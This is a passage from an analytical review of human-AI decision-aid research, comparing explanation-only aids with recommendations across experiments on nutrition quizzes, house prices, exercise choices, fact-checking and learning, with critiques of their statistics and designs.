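The user no longer has to guess which price the signs refer to, and she can see that only the fireplace favours a high price. Although the aid makes no recommendation, she can find the model's top answer by comparing the columns, because it has the largest total. The totals are only approximate when there are more than two answers. Houses that are not low-priced are a mixture of medium and high, and in that mixture old age and poor kitchens tend to go together, so the weights are not quite independent. An exact calculation gives "low" a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.6.

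This layout works for three prices but would not work for thousands of diseases. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest narrowing the options in stages, such as by first showing why the evidence favours a viral illness over a bacterial one and then why it favours flu over other viruses. Miller suggests leaving out unlikely options. With either method, the aid makes part of the decision, and a doctor may never consider a disease that it has removed.

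Miller intends the design for decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He concedes that it probably won't reduce mental effort and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design also preserves people's own standard of evidence. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words from a puzzle game and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no aid. The others had aids built on answers from the language model GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. The measure was the criterion from signal detection theory, which describes how readily someone says yes, separately from how well she tells true cases from false ones:

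$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes she accepts, $F$ is the share of false themes she accepts, and $Z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $c$ means she needs more evidence before saying yes.

Accuracy, again measured by Brier scores, did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no aid, and 0.34 lower for people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. It was 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, which was not a statistically significant difference. That group was the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

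Another group in this experiment, of a kind missing from the house-price study, saw a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Its criterion was still 0.21 lower, so evidence about other answers apparently did not cancel the effect of seeing a recommendation.

It is less clear whether that effect is a bias, as Benk and Miller call it. Unaided participants had a criterion of 1.16, so they were strongly inclined to say no, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The drops of 0.09 and 0.19 are also not far apart, given their standard errors of 0.06.

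### When the evidence favours a wrong answer

The main objection to showing evidence for every answer is that the evidence may be misleading. For one house in Le and colleagues' second experiment, every feature favoured a medium price, and the evidence against a high one was strong. Everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium, but the house had sold at a high price.

Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave it for future work. The problem seems systematic, though. When the prices are equally likely beforehand, the model predicts the answer with the most evidence, so whenever its prediction is wrong, the evidence it shows favours a wrong answer. Hiding the prediction doesn't change that, because the prediction and the evidence come from the same probabilities.

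How much harm this does depends on how one-sided the evidence is. If the model is wrong but uncertain, the user sees similar support for two answers and has a reason to think for herself. For another house, the evidence for low and for medium was about equally strong, and some participants wrote that it was hard to choose between them. But if the model is confident, the wrong answer looks clearly supported. An explanation-only aid shows her only one set of weights, so she can't easily tell whether the evidence is close or one-sided.

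Users can defend themselves by discounting evidence they know to be unreliable. Le and colleagues represent this by multiplying each feature's weight by a number for how important the user thinks the feature is. If a model counts dense hair around a skin lesion as evidence, a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis might multiply its weight by zero.

The advice they gave participants is harder to defend. They told people to treat construction, age and location as more important than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because the first three are harder to fix. But a weight measures how strongly a feature distinguishes one price from the others, and a feature that is easy to change can still be good evidence of what a house sold for. The clinician has a reason to think the model is wrong about hair, but someone without that kind of knowledge about house prices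 has no good way to tell which weights to discount.

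## The nutrition experiments on learning from explanations alone

In the house-price experiments, people often ignored the weights and priced the house themselves. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition quiz required a much easier inference, from a fact about food to a choice between two meals. Their results are the main evidence that people learn something by making such an inference.

The researchers expected a recommendation with an explanation to improve people's answers but teach them nothing. They also tested two designs they thought would improve answers and help people learn. In one, people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The other was an explanation-only aid, an idea taken from the navigation study in which people without turn arrows learned more.

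### Three questions on each fact

The quiz had 24 questions about eight facts, two each for carbohydrate, fat, protein and fibre. Each fact came up three times, with a different pair of meals each time. The first question was a pre-test of what the participant already knew, and the only feedback was "Correct" or "Not quite". The second was the intervention, where the designs differed. The third was a post-test, answered without help. Questions about different facts came in a random order.

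*The Role of Explanations in Casual Observational Learning about Nutrition* (Burgermaster, Gajos and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier version of the quiz, with pairs of meals that differed in one key ingredient. One question compared a latte to coffee with cream, and a later one compared oatmeal with milk to oatmeal with water. A participant who had learned that milk is high in carbohydrate could answer the second.

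Every participant went through three conditions, so each condition covered only two or three of their eight facts. Two of the conditions involved no AI and were the same in every experiment. With minimal feedback, participants answered the intervention question and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". With explanation feedback, they also saw a sentence such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", whether or not they had been right. In the 2017 study, explanations given after the answer raised accuracy on the later question from about 67% to about 75%, while a verdict alone raised it to 70%, which was not a significant gain. The two conditions therefore gave Gajos and Mamykina a low and a high benchmark for learning.

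In the third condition, participants had help from the "Meal Assistant", the simulated AI. They got no feedback on their answers to the intervention question, because people making real decisions rarely find out at once whether they were right. The instructions described the assistant as right most of the time but not always, although it was always right.

### Normalised change

Gajos and Mamykina reported both the immediate benefit and learning as normalised change, a measure that Marx and Cummings proposed in 2007 for comparing physics students' scores before and after a course. It divides a gain by the largest gain the person could have made, or a loss by the largest possible loss:

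$$c = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{later} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}} & \text{if later} > \text{pre} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{later} - \text{pre}}{\text{pre}} & \text{if later} < \text{pre} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if later} = \text{pre} \end{cases}$$

Here "pre" is the share of pre-test questions the person got right. For immediate benefit, "later" is the share of intervention questions she got right, and for learning, it is the share of post-test questions she got right.

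A participant who gets one of three pre-test questions right and two of three post-test questions right gains 1/3 out of a possible 2/3, so c is 1/2. If she had gone from two right to one, c would be −1/2.

Normalised change suits a quiz in which many people start with a perfect score on two or three questions. An older measure, normalised gain, is undefined for these people. According to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, a researcher who wants individual scores must either exclude these people or use normalised change.

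But a group that learns nothing can still score above zero on this scale. Going from two right out of three to three right counts as +1, while going from three right to two counts as only −1/3. Someone who learns nothing and always has a two-in-three chance of answering correctly will therefore score about +0.10 on average over three questions. The minimal-feedback scores for learning in the experiments, between 0.14 and 0.19, are not far above that, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

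Readers also cannot convert a mean score into a percentage of questions. Bao showed that, for the older measure, averaging individual gains generally gives a different result from calculating one gain from the average scores, and normalised change has the same problem.

### What each design taught

Each experiment tested one AI design against the same two conditions without AI.

| AI design | People | Benefit with AI | Benefit, minimal feedback | Learning with AI | Learning, minimal feedback | Learning, explanation feedback |
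|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation with explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation-only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs improved people's answers while the help was available. As Gajos and Mamykina had predicted, people who saw a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who got minimal feedback. People who answered before seeing the advice also learned no more, which Gajos and Mamykina had not predicted. These participants did use the advice, since their final answers were right more often than their first ones.

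The explanation-only group learned significantly more than the minimal-feedback group (p = 0.0007) and about as much as the explanation-feedback group. The difference from minimal feedback had an effect size of r = 0.23, between the usual benchmarks for a small effect (0.1) and a medium one (0.3).

Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new participants. The differences that had been significant were all significant again, with effects of similar size. For the replication, the paper reports 270 participants in some places and 300 in others. The correct number is probably 300, because the counts by gender and by recruitment source both add up to that.

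The immediate benefit was smaller than one might expect from an assistant that never made a mistake. Even if everyone had followed every recommendation, the average score would have been below 1, because people with a perfect pre-test cannot improve. If participants started at about 67%, as they did in 2017, it would have been somewhere between 0.55 and 0.7. The recommendation group scored 0.341, so its members must often have chosen the meal that the assistant advised against. People who ignored the recommendation may also have ignored the explanation, which would explain why they didn't learn. Designers usually worry about a different problem, in which people accept an answer without thinking.

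### Building the answer

Gajos and Mamykina think that people in the explanation-only group learned because they had to work out the answer themselves, and that a recommendation lets people choose a meal without thinking about the explanation.

They connect this to a theory from education research. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts what learners do into four modes. A passive learner only receives the material, for instance by reading it silently. An active learner does something with it, such as underlining. A constructive learner produces something beyond the material, such as an explanation of a step in her own words. In the interactive mode, two people do this in conversation and build on each other's contributions. The theory predicts more learning at each step from passive to interactive, on the grounds that a passive learner stores new information in isolation, an active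 one connects it with what she already knows, and a constructive one infers something new from it.

According to Gajos and Mamykina, the explanation-only aid made people think constructively, by combining the explanation with what they already knew. Advice given after people had answered may not have done this, because they could accept or reject it without relating it to what they knew.

It is doubtful whether the quiz meets the theory's own definition of constructive learning. Chi and Wylie classify learners by what they visibly do, and they count selecting an answer from a menu as only active because the learner produces nothing. Every version of the quiz ended with a choice between two meals. Chi and Wylie accept that people may think harder than their behaviour suggests, but they want researchers to confirm this by examining what learners produced, and a click gives researchers nothing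 to examine. They treat algebra as a borderline case, in which matching a problem to a formula and putting in the numbers is active, while reworking an unfamiliar problem is constructive. Finding the avocado on one of two plates seems closer to matching a problem to a formula.

The explanation-feedback condition is a more serious problem for this account. Those participants read the explanation after they had answered, yet they learned about as much as the explanation-only group (0.320 against 0.342). They also knew the right answer while they read, since "Not quite" reveals it when there are only two options. So people can learn these facts without working out an answer from them, even when they already know the answer.

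It is unclear, then, why people learned so little when they answered first and then saw the assistant's advice, since they too had made their own attempt before reading the same kind of sentence. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to information from human experts than from an AI, or to feedback on their answer than to optional advice. Being told whether the answer was right may also matter. Someone who reads "Not quite" knows that she was wrong and has a reason to find out why, whereas someone who disagrees with an assistant that is "right most of the time but not always" can decide that the assistant is wrong.

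These results fit a more modest account, in which people accept or reject the recommendation and neglect the explanation beside it. Hiding the recommendation would then help because it gets people to read the explanation. The experiments can't show whether people also have to reason from it.

### Arrows, labels and samples

Besides hiding the recommendation, the explanation-only design had green arrows on the screen pointing to the explanation, whereas the arrows in the other AI designs pointed to the recommended meal. People may have learned more from the explanation because the arrows led them to it.

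Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge this but think the effect was very small, because people learned reliably from explanation feedback, which had no arrows to draw attention to it. That result shows that people can learn from the explanation without arrows, but not what happens when arrows point somewhere else. In the recommendation design, the arrows drew attention to the answer and so away from the explanation, whereas in the feedback condition nothing competed with the explanation.

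The wording of the instructions also differed between designs. On the quiz's web page, *Nutrition Facts Test*, from Harvard's Intelligent Interactive Systems Group, some instructions offer "a recommendation" from the Meal Assistant and others offer "relevant information". People who expect information may read it more carefully than people who expect advice. The page also describes the research as an attempt to design activities that "help people learn useful knowledge". If participants read that before they started, some were probably trying to learn, so their learning was less incidental than the term "incidental learning" implies.

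A bigger weakness in the design is that Gajos and Mamykina never compared a recommendation with an explanation-only aid in the same experiment. The recommendation group beat its minimal-feedback condition by 0.017 on learning, and the explanation-only group beat its own by 0.204. Only one of these margins is statistically significant, but that does not establish that they differ from each other. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics puts the difference between them at a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

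The samples also differed. In the first experiment, 217 of the 251 participants were unpaid volunteers from LabintheWild, a website where people take tests to see how they compare with others. In the third, 185 of the 221 were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid a dollar each. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the replication used only volunteers and gave the same results, and learning from explanation feedback hardly varied across the three experiments (0.325, 0.354 and 0.320).

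### What kind of learning it was

The explanation-only aid gave people practice at almost exactly what the post-test required. They read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrate and looked for the meal containing milk, and on the post-test they had to remember that fact and look for milk again. Learning and applying a fact is useful, but many decisions depend on weighing several considerations, and the post-test doesn't show whether an explanation-only aid would improve that skill.

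The explanation also nearly determined the answer, since there were only two meals and usually only one fitted the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina point out that an aid for choosing among many medical treatments would first need to predict which alternatives the doctor has in mind. Otherwise, its explanation might contrast the treatment with one she had never considered.

People also had very little time to forget. The median participant finished the quiz in six minutes, or about 15 seconds per question. With 24 questions in random order, the post-test would come about six questions after the intervention on average, or a minute and a half later. A result after so short a delay shows that people had taken in the sentence, but not that they would still know it the next day.

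Gajos and Mamykina inferred cognitive engagement from learning, but if people can learn a fact just by reading it, more learning doesn't necessarily mean deeper thought. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) instead reports a survey that asked programming students about their engagement, with separate measures for passive, active and constructive engagement. In the larger of its two courses, only constructive engagement increased. Asking the same questions after the nutrition quiz could have shown whether explanation-only participants were making inferences or merely reading, at least as far as people can judge this about themselves.

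*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared people's engagement when they decided alone and when they had AI support. Engagement rose with textual explanations (p = 0.049) and more clearly when users entered their own thinking (p = 0.006). The second result fits the idea that people benefit from producing something themselves, which was not part of the nutrition quiz.

Gajos and Mamykina's first two experiments don't show that a recommendation always prevents learning. They cite an earlier project in which chess players learned from recommended moves with carefully written reasons, though they suspect that chess players think hard anyway. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) later found that people learned more with AI suggestions than without AI when the explanations addressed the answer each person was likely to give.

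### Who learned

Gajos and Mamykina also checked whether the explanation-only aid helped some people more than others. Participants had answered four questions from a longer questionnaire on Need for Cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers combined the third experiment with its replication and split people at a score of 3.25 on a five-point scale, which gave 207 people with high Need for Cognition and 229 with low. More than these 436 people took part, but some presumably left the questionnaire unfinished.

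With the explanation-only aid, the high group's learning score was 0.388 and the low group's was 0.255 (p = 0.02). The groups did not differ significantly with minimal feedback or explanation feedback.

People who enjoy thinking seem to get more from an aid that leaves the thinking to them. The group with low Need for Cognition probably gained something too, because its score of 0.255 is well above the 0.138 that participants in the third experiment scored with minimal feedback. That comparison is loose, since 0.138 is an average across people with high and low Need for Cognition and leaves out the replication.

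The evidence for the gap is moderate. Gajos and Mamykina made three comparisons between the groups, and a p-value of 0.02 is just above the 0.017 threshold that a standard correction for three tests would set. They also did not report testing whether the gap was larger with the explanation-only aid than in the other conditions.

A related experiment supports this pattern. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for instance by making people decide first. When the AI was wrong, these features significantly improved the overall performance of people with high Need for Cognition. People with low Need for Cognition improved only at spotting the main source of carbohydrate. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*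 (2025), people with high Need for Cognition also trusted and liked these features less than ordinary explanations, though they generally did better at the task.

Gajos and Mamykina see a wider pattern in which adding any kind of "intelligence" to software generally benefits people with high Need for Cognition the most. They worry that current trends in computing may therefore be creating new disparities. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites their result as one reason to treat Need for Cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users of AI support.

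Explanation feedback taught both groups about equally well, which may make it the fairer choice, but it depends on someone knowing the right answer soon after the person has decided. That is possible in a quiz or a training course, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment may not find out for months, if ever. An explanation-only aid can at least give her reasons while she is deciding.

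## Whether the learning recurs and lasts

The nutrition quiz tested people a minute or two after they had read a fact, and its assistant was never wrong. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues used a harder task and an assistant that made mistakes. Participants read about a fictional person and chose which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For example, Daniel is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, gets little exercise, wants to lose weight and become more flexible, and prefers to exercise alone and indoors. An expert in human movement had picked a better and a worse set for each person. The assistant's explanation gave one fact in favour of its choice, such as that pilates helps with flexibility.

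The simulated assistant was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. On those, it favoured the worse set and gave a true but unhelpful reason, for example that running would get the person to the highest intensity they could manage. Participants could therefore learn something true even when the assistant was wrong. These conditions were more favourable to explanations than ordinary use would be, because a real model that is wrong may also give false reasons.

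### Letting software choose the kind of help

Buçinca and colleagues wanted software that would pick the right kind of help for each question. It could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation that appeared only if the person clicked for it. They first had 142 people answer 33 questions each, with the kind of help assigned largely at random. An algorithm called Q-learning used these data to estimate how well each kind of help worked in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the person's Need for Cognition, the consideration that decided the question, whether the assistant was right, how well the person had done on that consideration so far, and how much they had known at the start.

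The algorithm scored each choice of help with

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and $d$ is 1 if she later answers a question on the same consideration correctly without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives a policy (a rule that assigns a kind of help to each situation) that aims only at accuracy now, and setting it to 1 gives a policy that aims only at learning.

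The policies optimized for learning varied with people's Need for Cognition. For people low in it, the algorithm most often chose the explanation alone. For people high in it, a recommendation with an explanation helped learning about as much as it helped accuracy. The policies optimized for accuracy mostly gave a recommendation when the assistant was right and withheld help when it was wrong. They could do this because the researchers had programmed the software with which answers were wrong, which they admit is unrealistic.

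The first experiment tested the policies on 316 new people. Those low in Need for Cognition did better on the final unaided questions after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy (p = 0.02), but no better than people who had seen a recommendation with an explanation every time. Among people high in Need for Cognition, the policy made no difference to learning.

The second experiment, with 964 participants, compared a group that saw only explanations throughout with a group that saw only recommendations with explanations, a comparison Gajos and Mamykina had not made within one experiment. Four more groups got the learning policy, the accuracy policy, a policy that combined both aims, or help chosen at random. Learning did not differ significantly across the six groups, either for people high in Need for Cognition or for people low in it. In a planned comparison of just the first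 two groups, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone (p = 0.04), but people high in it did not.

This is a partial replication at best, because the p-value is close to the usual threshold, the result comes from one of two subgroups, and the comparison includes about 70 people per design.

This finding is compatible with the nutrition result, though it may look like the reverse. The nutrition result showed that people high in Need for Cognition learned more from the explanation-only aid than people low in it, whereas this finding compares two aids used by the same kind of people. People who enjoy thinking may read the explanation whether or not an answer appears beside it, in which case hiding the answer would help them little.

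People who learned more from explanations alone also over-relied more on the assistant's hidden answers (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that these people had thought about the misleading explanation and found it plausible. If so, repeating a model's mistakes doesn't show that someone wasn't thinking, as is commonly assumed. In the first experiment, learning and over-reliance were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.008).

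Buçinca and colleagues give several reasons why none of the four kinds of help robustly improved learning. One is that learning is hard to detect when a few test questions at the end have to measure the effect of everything before them. They added test questions in the second experiment to measure learning better, but made room for them by cutting the questions with help from 21 to 15, which gave people less to learn from. They also point out that the explanations taught facts about exercises, while the task required trade-offs, such as weighing Daniel's goals against his preferences.

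The last reason seems the most important for decision aids in general. A person could know that pilates helps with flexibility and still not know how much flexibility should count in a decision, and they can't be expected to learn that from an aid that only supplies facts.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

In later work, Buçinca and colleagues kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. They argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people fail to learn partly because ordinary explanations don't address their misconceptions. The researchers call most explanations unilateral because they justify the model's answer without regard to what the user was thinking. A contrastive explanation instead gives reasons why the model's answer is better than the one the user would probably have given.

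Their system did this in four steps. One model chose an answer, and a second predicted what an average person would choose. A third component found how the two choices differed, and a language model turned these differences into an explanation. For example, if most people would recommend running to Daniel because he wants to lose weight, the explanation could focus on what running doesn't do for his flexibility and leave out what the two choices had in common.

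The experiment put 628 people into five groups. One had no AI and one saw unilateral explanations. The other three saw contrastive explanations, which gave reasons against the predicted human answer, a randomly chosen answer, or an answer the person had already given. People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer improved their unaided skill significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations, and their decisions with the aid were no less accurate. The random contrast did slightly worse than the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant.

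Asking people for their own answer first did not significantly change accuracy or learning compared with predicting that answer, but asking made them feel less competent and less autonomous.

These results count against the idea that an aid has to hide its answer for people to learn. They fit the more modest account of the nutrition results, since people may read an explanation that addresses their own mistake even with the answer beside it. The experiment had no explanation-only group, so it doesn't show whether giving both works better than hiding the answer. Like the learned-policy experiments, it measured only short-term effects.

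### A retest after ten days

Only one experiment here tested people after a real delay, and it concerned fact-checking. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. Users can ask about the claim's source, look up what professional fact-checkers have written, see evidence on narrower questions, or compare the best arguments on each side.

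The researchers tested Althea on 961 people and asked them to come back about ten days later to judge claims without it. People in the exploratory group chose among Althea's tools and revised their judgements as evidence came in. The summary group saw a suggested verdict with its sources. The self-search group investigated the claim without Althea, using their usual websites or tools. A passive group read unrelated news. At the follow-up, every group judged five new claims, and all but the self-search group also judged five claims from the first session.

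| Group | Accuracy, first session | Follow-up, same claims | Follow-up, new claims | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Both AI groups did very well while they had the system. Ten days later, they had kept about a third of their lead on the claims they had already checked. They were no better on new claims than people who had read the news, so what they had learned was specific to particular claims. The exploratory and summary groups did not differ significantly at any point.

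It isn't clear that the verdict was hidden from the exploratory group, so this result doesn't show that hiding it makes no difference. Churina and colleagues say in one place that the exploratory design gives no verdict, and in another that its users received one after reviewing the evidence. One of the tools also showed what professional fact-checkers had concluded, and nearly all the claims came from collections that fact-checkers had already judged, so a user who picked that tool would usually have found the answer. The experiment is therefore more informative about guided evidence in general than about withholding answers.

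Churina and colleagues also report that exploratory users kept up their checking habits after ten days, but their measure doesn't establish this. It records the size of the change between the two sessions but not its direction, so a drop in checking would score the same as an equally large increase.

The self-search group's 77.1% on new claims is the only gain that lasted, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The researchers recruited this group later and did not randomise people between it and the others, and fewer than half of its members returned. Those who did were probably slightly better to begin with. Based on the change that Churina and colleagues report, returners scored about 76% in the first session, compared with 73% for the whole group. This three-point difference is much too small to explain a lead of 16 to 18 points, but returners may also have been more motivated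 in ways that first-session accuracy doesn't capture.

The self-search group also practised in much the same way as it was later tested, whereas the other two groups lost a tool before the test. People could use any tool they liked in the first session, so some may have asked a chatbot, but the researchers did not record what they consulted.

### Hints in place of solutions

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial in which high-school students practised mathematics without AI, with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. According to Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, the hint version largely avoided this harm, whereas Liu,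 Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe it as a partial remedy. Neither summary reports that students learned more with hints than without AI.

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments in which people worked with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then did three problems without it. The researchers gave the assistant the solutions, so a participant could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Everyone could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had given up.

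In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. This probably overestimated the gap, because the researchers had excluded people who solved few of the earlier problems, and weaker participants could avoid exclusion with the AI's help. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample. The AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, a smaller but still significant difference, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the other group 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

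In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

People chose how to use the assistant, though, so the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may reflect who they were. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, although both had worked unaided. If self-selection can produce that gap, it could also produce the 11-point one. The groups had scored similarly on a pretest, but it had only three easy problems.

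In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants were asked to put six objects in order using five logical clues. In the middle phase, some could ask an AI, which was always right, for the position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

People got faster with practice, and those with cheap help improved least. Between the first and last phases, neither of which offered help, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak, because the comparison with the group without AI reached only p < 0.10 on a one-tailed test. Accuracy in the last phase did not differ between the groups. Wu and colleagues also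 fitted a statistical model of each person's ability, in which people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help. The number of requests made no difference once the model accounted for that share. People chose how long to try first, so this result is also a correlation.

All these experiments withheld a solution or gave it in pieces. A solution to a fraction problem contains the steps the student is supposed to learn, and she doesn't practise them if the AI does them for her. A decision recommendation is often just a choice between two or three options, and it replaces the work of weighing reasons. A hint usually gives the next step towards an answer that the student can check, whereas a model's explanation gives reasons for an answer that may be wrong. Revealing the position of one object differs from both because it gives part of the answer without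 any reason for it.

These studies support the claim that people who are handed answers practise less and do worse alone, which is half of the case for explanation-only aids. They offer little support for the other half, that people learn from reasons when nobody gives them the answer, because hints did no better than working without AI. A chess study by Poulidis and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues mention, seems closer to the design of a decision aid. In that study, the effects of AI help depended on whether it prescribed moves or only directed the player's attention.

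### Learning by checking

Trattner's verification learning theory, a preprint from October 2026, attempts to explain what people need to do during practice to keep a skill. It concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, with an assistant that gives a verdict. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement. Someone who copies this verdict learns nothing that would help with another claim, whereas asking whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about applies a rule that works on any topic. Trattner calls asking this question a check, even if the person gets the answer wrong.

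People check less when they think the assistant is reliable. In the theory, a person's estimate of its reliability is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\kappa\rho_0 + m}{\kappa + n}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the reliability she was told about, $n$ is the number of verdicts she has seen, $m$ is how many of them proved right, and $\kappa$ is how many verdicts' worth of evidence she takes the statement to be. Someone told that an assistant is right 75% of the time, who gives that statement the weight of five verdicts and then sees ten correct ones in a row, will put its reliability at 13.75/15, or about 92%. The probability that she checks the evidence is then

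$$q = T + (1 - T)\,h(\hat{\rho})$$

where $h$ falls as the estimate rises. $T$ is 1 if the task can't be answered correctly without a check, and 0 if she can copy the verdict. Trattner's example of a task with $T = 1$ asks which change to the evidence would alter the right response. Here the answer is that the trial would have to include adults who don't exercise regularly, and the verdict doesn't contain that answer.

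After each claim, she reads a correct explanation that names the rule and comes from a source other than the assistant. This adds one unit of strength to her memory of the rule if she made the check, but only a small fraction of a unit if she didn't. The strength fades over time, more slowly when the checks are spread out. In the strict version of the theory, her reason for checking makes no difference.

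It follows that people should learn less from an assistant they know is always right than from one that sometimes errs, provided that they can copy its verdicts. Telling people that it errs should also help, though less. Neither actual errors nor being told about them should make a difference when the task forces people to check. In Trattner's simulations, people checked 16% of claims when the assistant was described as always right, 40% when they were told that it erred, 57% when it did err, and all of them when the task required it. These figures illustrate the assumptions and are not evidence about real people.

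The theory makes no explicit prediction about explanations shown without a verdict. Trattner places the nutrition experiments at the boundary of what the theory covers because the AI supplied the explanations and, in the designs that gave a recommendation, showed the two together before people knew whether they were right. He proposes adding a group that practises without any verdict, to test whether an assistant improves on unassisted practice.

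Still, the mechanism suggests that a person will remember the rule better when there is no verdict to copy, because she has more reason to examine the evidence if she wants to answer correctly. How much better depends on how much of the reasoning she has to do herself. If the explanation says "The trial tested only trained athletes," she still has to notice that this doesn't match the claim. Adding "but the claim is about people who don't exercise" points out the mismatch for her, so she should learn little, even though the explanation states no verdict. By the same reasoning, the avocado sentence should teach more than red and green words in a hotel review, which a reader can count.

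Explanation-only aids also usually lack the correct feedback that the theory assumes. If a person checks the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion, nothing corrects her. The Althea researchers never told participants which claims were true, so the self-search result doesn't confirm the theory, although it looks like what the theory would predict.

Nobody appears to have tested the theory yet, and Trattner collected no data. Of his predictions about the direction of an effect, the riskiest is that people will remember more merely because they were told that the assistant makes mistakes, since earlier research on automated aids found that a warning protects people less than experiencing a failure. The hardest prediction to test will be that such a warning makes no difference once the task requires a check. By his estimate, ruling out a difference of more than two percentage points would take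 about 530 people in each group, all of whom would have to return months later.

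## The cost in decision accuracy

Someone pricing a house that goes on sale tomorrow mostly wants to get the price right, whether or not she learns anything from doing it. An aid that hides its answer removes some of the help she could use. The loss in accuracy depends on how often the model is right and on how people behave when they can't see its answer.

### From reliance rates to accuracy

A person working with a model can reach the right answer in two ways. Either the model is right and she gives the same answer, or the model is wrong and she gives a different answer that is correct. So

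$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-U) + (1-p)(1-O)\,c$$

where $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right, $U$ is under-reliance, $O$ is over-reliance, and $c$ is the chance that someone who departs from a wrong model answer is right herself.

Le and colleagues measured $U$ and $O$ for all three designs in their house-price experiment. They measured decision quality with the Brier score, which doesn't give the share of right answers, so we have to assume a value for $c$. When a question has two possible answers, $c$ is 1, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one. With three prices, someone who rejects a wrong "low" can still pick "medium" for a house that sold at a high price. Choosing at random between the two remaining prices gives $c = 0.5$.

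Assuming $c = 1$ favors the explanation-only aid the most, because it counts every departure from a wrong answer as a success, and people using that aid depart from wrong answers more often. The model was right half the time in the experiment, so the recommendation group's accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.822 + 0.5 × 0.261, or 54%. The explanation-only group's would be 0.5 × 0.587 + 0.5 × 0.458, or 52%. This small difference is consistent with the Brier scores, which hardly differed between the two groups.

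The same rates give very different results for a better model:

| Model is right on | Assumed $c$ | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 1 | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| 50% of cases | 0.5 | 48% | 41% | 49% |
| 70% of cases | 1 | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| 70% of cases | 0.5 | 61% | 48% | 60% |
| 90% of cases | 1 | 77% | 57% | 73% |
| 90% of cases | 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 70% |

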